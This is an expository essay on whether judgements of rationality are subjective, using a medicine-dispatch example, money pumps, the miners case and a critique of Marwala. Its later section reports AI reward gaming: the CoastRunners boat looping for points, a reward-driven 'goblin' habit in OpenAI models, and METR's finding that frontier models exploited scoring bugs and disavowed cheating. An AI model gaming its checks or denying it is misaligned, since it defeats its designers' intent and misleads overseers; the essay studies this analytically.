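# Is rationality subjective? What counts as a rational decision by an AI system

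## What a judgement of rationality contains

Rationality is a standard for assessing beliefs and decisions. Roughly, a belief is rational if it fits its holder's evidence, and a decision is rational if it makes sense given what the decider wants and believes. People apply the standard to one another, economists apply it to consumers and firms, and computer scientists have made it a central idea of artificial intelligence (AI).

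Researchers agree much less about what the standard is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes rationality as one of the field's most central and least well-defined concepts. Part of the explanation is historical. Hahn's *Human Rationality in Research* (2026) points out that researchers measure rationality against several standards of very different ages. Logic goes back to antiquity, probability theory and decision theory to the seventeenth century, and game theory to the early twentieth. The idea that an agent with limited resources can be rational by adapting to its surroundings is more recent still.

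A *verdict*, meaning here a judgement that a particular decision was or was not rational, therefore depends on more than what happened. Two people can agree on everything a machine did and still reach opposite verdicts.

### Sixty doses by road or a hundred by drone

A dispatch system has to get medicine to a remote clinic. It can send 60 doses by road, which are certain to arrive, or 100 doses by drone. The drone has a 0.7 probability of getting through, and if it goes down, all 100 doses are lost. Which should the system choose?

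The standard tool for such questions is expected utility theory. It starts from a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. To find the *expected utility* of an option, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(option) = Σ probability(outcome, given the option) × utility(outcome)

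The rule is then to pick the option with the highest total. Suppose utility is the number of doses that arrive. The drone scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 and the road scores 60, so the system should send the drone.

But perhaps the first few dozen doses will go to patients who would die without them, and the rest to patients who could wait a week. Then each extra dose is worth a little less than the one before. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000. A simple way to model this is to let utility be the square root of the number of doses. The drone now scores 0.7 × √100 = 7.0 and the road scores √60, or about 7.75, so the system should use the road.

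Both utility functions rank the outcomes identically, with 100 doses best, 60 next and none worst, but the gaps between the outcomes differ. On the plain count, going from 60 doses to 100 is worth two-thirds as much as going from none to 60; on the square-root function, it is worth less than a third as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example of the same reversal, in which a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With one set of utilities, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. With another set that ranks the outcomes in the same order, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. So a ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine which option is best. However, multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant, or adding the same amount to each, never changes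 which option is best.

The choice of utility function also matters less often than one might fear. The drone is the better option on the plain count whenever its chance of arriving exceeds 0.6, and on the square-root function whenever it exceeds about 0.775. Both calculations would favour the drone if it were 90% reliable and the road if the drone were 50% reliable. They disagree only when the drone's chance of arriving is between the two thresholds, as 0.7 is.

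### The inputs and who supplies them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory into three parts: a utility function, a probability function, and a rule for combining them. Critics have challenged each part, because some goods may be impossible to compare, some evidence may be too thin to support a precise probability, and some people care about the worst case more than a weighted average allows. A judgement about a machine's rationality must also account for its limited time and memory, and it depends on someone treating the machine's output as a decision.

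| Input | In the dispatch case | Who may supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The number of doses delivered, or its square root | Designer or user; the agent, if it learns its goal |
| Probabilities | A 0.7 chance that the drone arrives | Designer at the start; the agent, as flight records come in |
| Attitude to risk | How heavily the chance of losing everything should weigh | User or designer |
| Limits on computing | How long the system can spend on weather forecasts | Designer, through the hardware and the deadline |
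| Reading of the behaviour | Treating the program's output as a choice in pursuit of deliveries | Observer |
| Norms | Maximising expected utility, or some rival rule | Assessor |

The *agent* is the system that decides. The *designer* builds it, and the *user* is the person it acts for. The *observer* interprets its behaviour as the pursuit of goals, and the *assessor* judges the decision. One person can have several of these roles, and an engineer reviewing the system's logs probably has three. The roles are still worth separating because a verdict can change with the agent's goals or with the assessor, and these are different kinds of change.

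The observer is the easiest part of the judgement to overlook. On the usual view, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an observer who credits a person, an animal or a machine with a belief or desire already expects it to act sensibly in light of that belief or desire. Hahn raises the extreme case of slime mould, which has no brain but whose foraging researchers have studied as decision-making. She treats whether AI systems reason or decide at all as a largely conceptual question, and whether their behaviour satisfies the norms of rationality as a wholly empirical one. The distinction is useful but not quite clean, since nobody can test whether a system maximises expected utility without first settling what its utilities are.

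### Good decisions and good luck

Suppose the system, counting doses, sends the drone, and it crashes in a lake, so the clinic gets nothing. On the odds the system had, this would happen three times in ten, and the crash doesn't make sending the drone a worse decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) state the strict principle that information that appears only after a decision is irrelevant to the quality of that decision.

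People find this hard to stick to. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performs a bypass operation on a man of 55. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, though they were given the same odds in both versions. The sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showing the different outcomes to different people. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the replication as successful.

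Outcomes can still be evidence about a decision. If the head of the clinic does not know what odds the system was working with, a crash gives her some reason to suspect that they were bad. Baron and Hershey allow for this, and also for using outcomes to correct the probabilities in later, similar decisions. If 50 of the first 100 drones crash, a system that still uses a probability of 0.7 for the 101st is making a mistake, but this does not mean its first decision was mistaken.

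That fault also begins as a fault of belief. Philosophers distinguish *epistemic* rationality, which concerns what to believe, from *practical* rationality, which concerns what to do. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of how different disciplines use the word "rationality", traces the distinction to Aristotle and links it to one that AI researchers draw between rational reasoning and rational behaviour. A system can fail at either one alone. It might misread the flight records and then choose correctly given its mistake, or read them correctly and then send the worse vehicle. AI researchers mostly assess behaviour because it is easier to observe.

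### Coherence and the money pump

Some criticisms of an agent concern its *coherence*, which is how well its preferences and beliefs fit with one another, and require no opinion about its goal or its evidence. The best-known example is the *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss.

Suppose the dispatch system can also book a boat. It prefers the road to the drone, the drone to the boat, and the boat to the road, and will pay a dollar to swap any booking for one it prefers. It starts with the road. A broker offers it the boat, then the drone, then the road again, charging a dollar for each swap, and it accepts every time. The system now has its original booking and is three dollars poorer, and the broker can start over. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic who pays a dean $20 each time he exchanges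 job contracts and is down $60 when he gets his first contract back.

An obvious reply is that a system that knows all the offers in advance can avoid exploitation by reasoning backwards. It would accept the last swap, so taking the drone means ending up with the road and three dollars less. It would rather keep the boat, so it pays one dollar for the boat, which it prefers to the road, and stops there.

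Gustafsson accepts that a system with foresight can avoid the simple pump, and answers with a different sequence, which he calls the Upfront Money Pump. The broker first offers to let the system keep the road for a dollar. If it refuses, he offers the drone in exchange for the road, and if it refuses again, he offers the boat. Accepting either of the first two offers ends the bargaining. Here foresight leads the system to pay. It knows it would accept the boat at the final offer, so at the middle offer it would take the drone, which it prefers to the boat. Refusing the opening offer would therefore leave it with the drone. It prefers keeping the road at a dollar less, so it pays the dollar, even though it could have kept the road for nothing by refusing all three offers.

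One response is to describe the outcomes more finely. Perhaps the road after paying for what was free is a different outcome from the road with a dollar missing, and the system dislikes the first more. But with fine enough descriptions, any sequence of choices counts as consistent. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. I find no fault in the motive, but applying this rule means that someone has to judge what an agent may reasonably care about, in what looked like a purely formal test.

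Money pumps can support more than a ban on cyclic preferences. Expected utility theory, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes, follows from four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two options. Transitivity requires that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, leaves their order unchanged. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, a gamble between A and C at some odds is exactly as good as B. Gustafsson argues that money pumps establish the first three axioms but fall just short of establishing continuity. His critics reply, among other things, that an agent can avoid being money-pumped by making a plan and sticking to it.

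None of this touches the goal. A system that consistently preferred to deliver no medicine at all would lose nothing to the broker.

### Coherence and reasons

Coherence doesn't guarantee sensible beliefs either. Suppose the system uses the square-root function and is 99% confident that the drone will get through a thunderstorm, though nothing in the flight records supports this. The drone now scores 9.9 against 7.75 for the road, so the system sends the drone. The choice fits the system's goal and beliefs, but most people would still object to it.

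Philosophers call an agent *structurally* rational, or coherent, when its attitudes fit together, and *substantively* rational when it responds correctly to reasons, for instance by believing what its evidence supports. Way (2022) gives the distinction in about these words in *Fitting Things Together*. Someone who bets their life savings on a horse may be entirely coherent but substantively irrational, because there were strong reasons not to bet.

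Judgements about coherence are easier to agree on than judgements about whether someone responds correctly to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but both can see that he should not hold the two together. To judge whether he responds correctly to reasons, they would need to know what evidence he has and what it supports.

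Philosophers disagree about whether the overconfident dispatch system is irrational. Some use the word only for incoherence. They argue that rationality depends only on what is in the agent's mind, whereas reasons can lie outside it. For example, a woman who eats fish without knowing that it contains salmonella has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is not irrational. Defenders of the broader view reply that only the reasons her evidence makes available should count, so she is rational on their view too. The dispatch system is still irrational on that view, because its own records gave it no ground for 99%. The orthodox position in epistemology is also that ignoring one's evidence is irrational. Decision theory offers only a minimal account of rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, and leaves aside which values and beliefs are reasonable.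 A system can therefore meet decision theory's standard and still be irrational by the epistemological one.

### Definitions in four disciplines

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi find similar divisions between fields. In AI, a rational agent acts to achieve the best expected outcome. In economics, it maximises utility and has consistent preferences. Philosophers put more weight on justification, so that a preference is rational if the agent reached it by sound reasoning. Psychologists have not agreed on a definition. One camp, following Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, measures people's reasoning against logic and probability theory and finds systematic errors. The other, with Gerd Gigerenzer as a leading figure, holds that the shortcuts in that reasoning are rational given people's limited knowledge, attention and computing power.

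The scheme is coarse, and the survey notes how close economists and philosophers are on consistency, but the distinctions still affect verdicts. If the dispatch system did no calculation and simply followed the rule "use the road whenever it is open", an AI researcher would want to know how many doses arrived over a year. An economist would check whether the choices were consistent, which they could easily be. A philosopher might ask what justifies the rule, and the two camps of psychologists would probably disagree over whether it is a bias or a clever shortcut.

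Developers train large language models on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, but people judge the models' answers for correctness and sound reasoning. A model can therefore predict well and still look irrational to its readers. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call this mismatch the GenAI Evaluation Paradox. It applies best to the initial training, since developers afterwards tune their models for other qualities as well. But a similar mismatch can arise with other AI systems, because the designer picks one performance measure and the assessor may apply another.

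Some inputs to a judgement of rationality look like matters of fact, such as how often drones crash. Others look more like decisions, such as whether to use the number of doses or its square root. Which inputs are open to choice, and whose choice is it?

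## Subjective, relative and objective: what each word claims

Someone who says that rationality is subjective may be making any of at least five claims. The dispatch system can illustrate all of them.

- Whether a choice is rational depends on the agent's information. If the system counts doses, sending the drone is rational when its records put the chance of arrival at 0.7 and irrational when they put it at 0.5.
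- Whether a choice is rational depends on the agent's goals. At the same 0.7, a system that counts doses should send the drone, and a system that uses the square root should use the road.
- Whether a choice is rational depends on the standards of whoever judges it. One assessor goes by expected utility and approves of the drone. Another goes by the worst possible outcome and condemns it. Each verdict is true by the standards of the person who gives it and false by the other's.
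- More than one choice can be rational. If the drone's chance of arriving were exactly 0.6, both options would score 60, and the system could pick either. A norm that allows this is *permissive*.
- A verdict states no fact. On an expressivist view such as the philosopher Allan Gibbard's, someone who calls the choice rational is expressing her acceptance of norms that permit it.

If a verdict varies with the agent's information or goals, it is *agent-dependent*, and "subjective" is a fair word for it. If it varies with the judge while everything about the agent stays the same, it is *assessor-dependent*, and "relative" is the better word. The two are easy to confuse, but a verdict can be highly subjective in this sense even if there is a single correct norm. Under expected utility theory, for example, the rational choice varies with the agent's goals and information, but the rule for determining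 it is the same for everyone.

We can distinguish agent-dependence from assessor-dependence by changing the judge while keeping the agent's records, goal, hardware and actions fixed, then checking whether the truth of the verdict changes. A different verdict from the new judge isn't enough, because he may have misread the log and wrongly think that the system had a figure of 0.5. For assessor-dependence, both verdicts have to be true, each from its own judge's position.

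The test does not detect permissiveness, because a norm can permit two choices no matter who is judging. An expressivist would probably object to the question, because on the simplest version of expressivism a verdict is neither true nor false, so its truth cannot change.

We also need to separate a person's information from their goals. Coons and Faraci (2010), in *First-Personal Authority and the Normativity of Rationality*, adapt a well-known example of Bernard Williams's. Alan is in a bar and wants a glass of gin. He believes the glass in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. He should drink it given his goals and beliefs, but not given his goals and the facts, because he also wants to stay alive. Coons and Faraci argue against Nicholas Southwood, who held that the requirements of rationality are demands of a person's own standpoint, made up of beliefs, desires, hopes and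 values together. They reply that Alan's belief about the glass is only his best guess about how to get what matters to him, not part of what matters to him. "Relative to Alan's point of view" can therefore mean relative to his goals and beliefs, or relative to his goals given the facts.

### Ten miners in one of two shafts

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss a case in which the agent's information is decisive. They take it from Derek Parfit, who credited Donald Regan. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block one, all the water goes into the other and drowns anyone inside. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway, and only the lowest miner drowns.

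| Miners saved | If they are in A | If they are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 |

If the two locations are equally likely, blocking one shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. If every life counts equally, blocking a shaft is the better bet only when the rescuers are more than 90% sure where the miners are. Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither, and they expect most moral theories to imply this, including those that don't require maximising expected utility.

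However, this is false on one definition of "ought". According to *objectivism*, an agent ought to do whatever is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. The rescuers then ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, which doesn't help them because they don't know which shaft that is. Blocking neither shaft is still the right decision, even though they know for certain that it is not what they ought to do in this sense.

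Objectivists reply, following G. E. Moore, that we may be justified in saying that we ought to do whatever is probably best in light of the facts. But that would rule out blocking neither shaft, which has no chance of being best in light of the facts. Following this rule is also a mistake in less dramatic cases. In *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014), MacFarlane imagines someone who buys three rubber ducks for a child and then learns that one in every hundred from that manufacturer leaks toxic chemicals. The chance that all three are safe is about 97%, so it is probable that the buyer ought, objectively, to keep them, but clearly the buyer should throw them all away. Gibbard's diagnosis, which Kolodny and MacFarlane endorse, is that facts about what is objectively best only rank the outcomes, and a ranking is not enough here, just as it was not enough for the drone and the road.

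According to *subjectivism*, an agent ought to do what is best in light of what it knows at the time. This gives the right answer for the rescuers, and it is close to what one usually wants to know about a machine's decision. Neither definition refers to a judge, so once the facts and the rescuers' information are fixed, the objective answer and the information-relative answer don't depend on who is asking.

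The objective answer is tempting partly because it seems provable. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A, and if they are in B, we ought to block B. They are in A or in B, so either we ought to block A or we ought to block B. Each premise sounds right, but the conclusion contradicts the obvious answer, which is that we ought to block neither.

Kolodny and MacFarlane's explanation is that "if the miners are in A" adds to the information used to judge what we ought to do, and "we ought to block A" is true relative to that enlarged information. But the miners may be in A without the rescuers knowing it, and relative to what the rescuers know, it is not true that they ought to block A. So one cannot always infer "we ought to do X" from "P" and "if P, we ought to do X". That inference is an instance of *modus ponens*, perhaps the most basic rule in logic, and giving it up seems a serious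 drawback. Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that most ordinary uses of the rule still work. It is safe when the reasoner already knows that P and, roughly, when the conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's information, as in "if the miners are in A, they have a jackhammer".

The fallacy also matters in practice. A planning program that found the best action for each possible location, and then chose only among those actions, would never evaluate the option of leaving both shafts open.

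### When the judge knows more than the agent

Suppose an adviser arrives who knows the miners are in shaft A. The rescuer says, "I ought to leave both shafts open." The adviser says, "No, you ought to block shaft A." What is the adviser talking about?

On the subjectivist definition, the adviser's claim is about what is best given the rescuer's information, so it is false, and she knows it. Even if hearing the claim gives the rescuer the evidence that makes it true, the two are then talking about different bodies of evidence, so they do not disagree, despite the "No". And a rescuer with good reason to distrust the adviser would not gain her knowledge.

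Many philosophers would say that "ought" has two senses, and that the rescuer is using the subjective one and the adviser the objective one. This also leaves them talking past each other. Kolodny and MacFarlane also describe a variant that fits neither sense. Here the adviser doesn't know where the miners are, but she understands how the water will flow. Blocking A will save nine miners wherever they are, while leaving both shafts open will save all ten or none, so she advises blocking A. That is not the best option on the rescuer's information or in light of all the facts, since one of the other two options would save everybody. Her "ought" would need a third sense, and further variants would need more. Frank Jackson called this an "annoying profusion of oughts".

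*Contextualists* avoid multiplying meanings by giving "ought" one meaning, whose reference depends on the speaker's information, much as the reference of "here" depends on the speaker's location. But the adviser seems to contradict the rescuer, whereas someone in Miami who says "it is warm here" does not contradict someone in Anchorage who says that it isn't. A more flexible contextualist can let "ought" refer to the pooled information of everyone in the conversation. Corrections can also come from outside the conversation, though, for instance from physicists who are running an experiment in a neighbouring shaft and hear noises. If the information of every possible adviser counts, the rescuer no longer has grounds for saying that they ought to block neither shaft.

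MacFarlane's alternative is that the truth of the remark depends on the information of whoever assesses it. He calls an expression that behaves like this *assessment-sensitive*. Simplifying a little, the two rules for "the agent ought to do X" are:

Contextualism: the remark, made in context c, is true if and only if X is best given the information in c.

Under relativism, the remark made in context c₁ is true as assessed from context c₂ if and only if X is best given the information in c₂.

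In *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity*, MacFarlane says that contextualism and relativism will typically agree about when people may assert something but differ about when they must retract it. At noon, for example, the rescuer says that they ought to block neither shaft, and at five past she hears tapping from shaft A. If contextualism is right, her earlier remark was true and she can stand by it, though she would say something different now. If relativism is right, she must retract it, even though she was entitled to make it at noon. MacFarlane's own example is someone who says during a pregnancy that it might be a boy, and has to retract this after a girl is born.

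The same choice of theories arises when judges share all their information but differ in their standards, as when one assessor goes by expected utility and her colleague goes by the worst case. On a contextualist reading, "rational" means something like "rational by my standards", so both assessors' remarks are true and they have nothing to argue about. Wright (2016), in *Assessment-Sensitivity and the Manifestation Challenge*, describes a view between contextualism and relativism, which MacFarlane calls *nonindexical contextualism*. On this view, the two assessors are disputing a single claim, but whether each remark is true depends on the speaker's own standards. Wright grants that this view, which allows for "your truth" and "my truth", may at first seem a decent approximation to the popular notion of relativism. MacFarlane doesn't call it relativism, because each remark still has one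 truth value, whoever evaluates it. On his relativism, each assessor has to count her own remark as true and the other's as false, and there is no neutral position from which one of them is right.

So the test has to be a little stricter, keeping the agent and the particular remark fixed and changing only the person who evaluates the remark. Otherwise tiredness would count as relative, because "I am tired" can be true when one person says it and false when another does.

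MacFarlane argues that "tasty", "knows", "might" and "ought", among other words, are assessment-sensitive, but his discussion of "ought" counts against extending this to "rational" in any simple way. In one example, Fatma is investigating a murder, and all her evidence points to the butler. We have conclusive evidence, which she lacks, that the gardener did it and framed the butler. If we are advising her, we should say that she ought to believe the gardener did it. But if we want to know whether she was reasonable, MacFarlane says, the relevant information may shift from ours to hers, and we can then say that she believed just what she ought to have believed. He still counts "ought" as assessment-sensitive, because the assessor's situation determines whose information matters.

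A judgment of rationality is about whether the agent was reasonable. It should therefore not change as the judges learn more, which fits the principle that information learned after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality. If judgments of rationality are relative, it must be because judges have different norms. Whether one set of norms is correct for all judges is a separate dispute.

### Rational by one's own standards

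Standards of rationality can vary from case to case without being those of the person judging. The philosopher Richard Foley proposed in 1987 that a belief is rational if it meets the believer's own standards. As Alston (1989) explains in *Foley's Theory of Epistemic Rationality*, Foley begins with the goal of now believing what is true and not believing what is false. A belief is rational for someone if, on careful enough reflection, she would think that holding it was an effective way to achieve that goal. She would think so if she had an argument for the belief that, on reflection, she would regard as likely to lead from true premises to a true conclusion, and if she would find no good reason to suspect its premises. Her standards need not actually lead to the truth.

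By the test, this is agent-dependence. A judge who accepts Foley's account has to apply the believer's deepest standards, whatever he thinks of them, and replacing him with another judge changes nothing. The agent's own standards simply join its information and its goals as things the verdict depends on. The dispatch system that was 99% confident of getting a drone through a thunderstorm would be rational, on this account, if its standards upheld the figure after reflection. (Someone would first have to decide what counts as reflection in a program, and more computing time is not obviously the answer.)

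A cruder view is that being rational means following whatever rules one accepts. The blog post *How Objective is Rationality?* (2005) raises the good objection that a person who accepted no rules of reasoning could then never be irrational. Adding a rule against breaking one's own rules doesn't help, because the same person could reject that too. Foley can partly avoid this problem, because someone who accepted no rules would regard no argument as likely to lead to the truth, and so would have few, if any, rational beliefs.

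People with overly permissive standards are a harder case for Foley. Alston imagines a woman who trusts her intuition enormously. She thinks she can tell just by looking at someone that he habitually betrays confidences, and concludes that he is untrustworthy. Her belief can satisfy Foley's conditions, and Alston argues from this case that rationality of this kind contributes less to knowledge than Foley thought, even when the belief is true. The blog post favours the evidence-based view, on which the overconfident dispatch system is irrational. On this view, rationality still depends on information but no longer on the agent's standards.

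Foley distinguished three conceptions of a rational means to a goal. In the drone example, a means is rational on the radically objective conception if it will in fact get the medicine there, and on the radically subjective conception if the system believes it will. On Foley's own conception, it is rational if the system would believe this on reflection. He did not think his conception was intrinsically more appropriate than the others. Alston welcomes this admission and suggests asking what each conception is good for. He would feel misled if someone told him what it was rational for a third person to believe about an investment, and turned out to mean rational by that third person's weird standards.

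An assessor can choose which conception of rationality she is asking about, but once she has specified it, whether a decision is rational in that sense does not depend on her.

### Marwala's argument that machine rationality is subjective

In *Relative rationality*, the engineer Tshilidzi Marwala (2019) concludes that machine rationality is subjective. He uses "relative" in the title and "subjective" in the subtitle without distinguishing between them. The four grounds he gives for his conclusion support different claims.

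The first concerns ties. Suppose Thendo wants to fly from Johannesburg to Cairo. Flying through London at twice the price of a direct flight would be irrational if he gained nothing from it. But if two airlines offer direct flights at the same price, both may have equal utility for him. Marwala says that a machine facing such a tie should choose at random to avoid deadlock, and he defines machine subjectivity as this kind of random choice.

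This is a mild form of permissiveness. The norm is still to maximise utility, which allows either direct flight and rules out the detour, whoever is judging. MacFarlane gives an example with the same structure. Two children are drowning, equally far away and equally precious to you, and you can save only one. You ought to save one of them, but there is no particular child you ought to save. A random choice is not subjective either, because it reflects nobody's goals or point of view. Marwala also allows Thendo to pick Lufthansa because the name sounds better. If he cares about the name even slightly, the flights were not tied and he has maximised utility. If he doesn't care, his choice is as arbitrary as a coin toss.

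Marwala's argument from conflicting goals is better. A stronger aircraft is heavier and burns more fuel, so the designer assigns weights to strength and fuel economy, combines them into one goal, and optimises that. Different weights lead to different points on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of designs where any gain in one respect means a loss in the other. According to Marwala, where one ends up on the frontier is completely subjective.

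Suppose that design P scores 9 for strength and 4 for economy, design Q scores 7 for both, and design R scores 6 for both. If strength has weight w and economy has weight 1 − w, P totals 4 + 5w, Q totals 7 and R totals 6. P is the best design when w is above 0.6, and Q is the best when w is below 0.6. The rational choice therefore depends on the designer's goals, which the weights represent, just as the choice between road and drone depended on the utility function. Q is the right choice for a designer who gives strength a weight of 0.5, even if someone reviewing the plans cares only about strength.

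Changing the weights can't justify every design, either, so "completely" is too strong. No weighting makes R the best design, because Q is better in both respects. Marwala himself observes that a plane made of very light material might break apart in the air and kill the passengers, which is a reason to rule out one end of the frontier.

An assessor could judge the finished aircraft by her own weights. She might be asking whether it serves her purposes, which is a different question from whether the designer chose well given his. Or she might think his weights are mistaken. To establish assessor-dependence from this, Marwala would need to argue that the assessor and the designer can both be right about the weights, and he doesn't.

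Marwala's next argument concerns the choice of inputs for any predictive model. A model might forecast tomorrow's noon temperature from the noon temperatures of the last two days. Its designer could add more inputs, but marginally relevant ones make the model needlessly complex and less effective. She must balance the number of inputs against the model's complexity, and Marwala calls her choice subjective.

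But she can test much of it. She can run models with two, five and twenty inputs on unseen days and compare the errors. She can't determine by testing how much extra computing a gain in accuracy is worth, because that again depends on how she weights her goals. The inputs she picks also affect what the finished system knows, so two well-built systems may rationally make different forecasts for the same day. None of this makes the truth of a verdict depend on who is judging.

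Marwala also mentions that for many problems a machine cannot be sure that the best solution it has found is the best possible. This makes it uncertain whether a decision was optimal, but it doesn't make the answer subjective, because whether a better solution exists doesn't depend on whether the search finds it.

The last ground is that machines trained on data from subjective humans are themselves subjective. Marwala asserts this in a sentence without arguing for it. A model trained on film ratings has learned from people's tastes, but its prediction that a particular viewer will give a film four stars is either right or wrong. Human data can shape a machine's goals if the designer trains it to produce what people like, and can distort its information if the records contain people's errors. In both cases, whether the machine's decision is rational depends on facts about the machine. The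 data could also shape a judge, since a machine trained to grade other systems' decisions would pick up the standards of the people who supplied its examples. Two such machines might well disagree, but, as with two people, that would not show that both were right.

So Marwala's conclusion is correct if "subjective" means agent-dependent, but a defender of expected utility theory would already have accepted it. If "subjective" means assessor-dependent, his four grounds do not establish the conclusion.

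Marwala returned to the question in *Rational Machines and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which has a chapter named after the paper's subtitle and an appendix headed "Subjectivity vs Relativity". The paper needed this distinction. Drawing it makes it easier to see that the four grounds concern the agent and the permissiveness of the norm, but does not strengthen them. An argument for relativity would need an example of two judges who agree on everything about the machine, give opposite verdicts, and are both right. The publisher's description of the book includes the claim that optimally designed machines are more rational than human beings. That comparison needs a single scale for machines and people, and if the scale varied with the judge, another judge could correctly reverse the ranking.

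## What the designer sets: the goal, the hardware and the environment

The standard definition of a rational agent in AI comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Desai and Riedl (2026) quote it in full in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. Roughly, a rational agent uses everything it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge to select the action with the best expected score on its *performance measure*. A performance measure is a rule for scoring what happens, such as one point for every dose that reaches the clinic.

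Programmers normally set the measure, so calling it the agent's own is slightly misleading. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* describes the utility function as external to the agent and as defining the problem that the designer has to solve. The agent doesn't need to represent the function, so a designer can score even a dispatch system that just uses the road whenever it is open.

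This makes rationality easy to define for a machine. It also means that a machine can be rational in pursuit of something nobody wanted.

### A boat race and some goblins

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

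Whether this was rational depends on the goal, but not on who is judging. The strategy earned a better score than racing, since OpenAI reports that no normal run of the course could match it. It may not have been the best possible strategy, because a boat that circled without catching fire might have scored even more. But it completely failed to do what the researchers intended. Their mistake was in the choice of reward. They used the game's score because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

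Designers can sometimes prevent this kind of mistake. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, treats the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, which rewards steps along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". This means that the designer gives each position on the course a number that rises towards the finish, and bases these rewards only on changes in that number. If later rewards are not discounted, a boat that goes round in a circle then earns nothing overall from them, because its gains and losses over the lap cancel out.

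OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit that appeared in its language models with GPT-5.1. After that model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and a playful one called Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". When OpenAI audited its training, it found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had an unintended effect. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

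Within the Nerdy setting, mentioning goblins earned reward without helping the designers, as lapping the lagoon did. But the habit spread to other answers, where OpenAI had not applied the reward. According to OpenAI, a style learned in one setting can transfer to others, and later training on the models' own answers can reinforce it. Outside the Nerdy setting, goblins served neither the reward as written nor the intention behind it. So one can't always defend a trained system's habit by pointing to the reward that produced it.

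### Whose goal counts

The dispatch system's designer might score it by the number of doses, while its user, the head of the clinic, prefers the square root of that number. At odds of 0.7, sending the drone is rational by the designer's goal but irrational by hers. Training might also leave the system with a tendency that neither of them chose, such as favouring the vehicle whose delivery is scanned soonest.

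METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports similar behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). It found that models from several developers got impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up. METR does not attribute this to misunderstanding, because the models showed awareness that users did not want it and disavowed cheating when asked. The boat had no information about what the researchers wanted beyond the score, but these models apparently had some, so it is harder to excuse them on grounds of ignorance. Whether a high score was really their goal depends on how one interprets their behaviour.

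A user who asks whether her system made a rational choice usually has one goal in mind, though she may never have stated it. Giving one verdict for each possible goal may therefore not be enough to answer her question.

Lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem in the law of agency, where a *principal* authorises an agent to act on her behalf but can't specify everything in advance. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who receives a document at three in the afternoon. It has to reach an office about 250 miles away by nine the next morning. His boss says it is urgent and picks up the phone before he can ask anything. He sends it by FedEx for $150, though UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Did he have the authority to spend that much?

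Desai and Riedl think he probably did. According to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American agency law, an agent has authority only if he reasonably believed that the principal had consented to the act. Given the urgency and the lack of further instructions, a reasonable person in the assistant's position could have believed that FedEx was acceptable.

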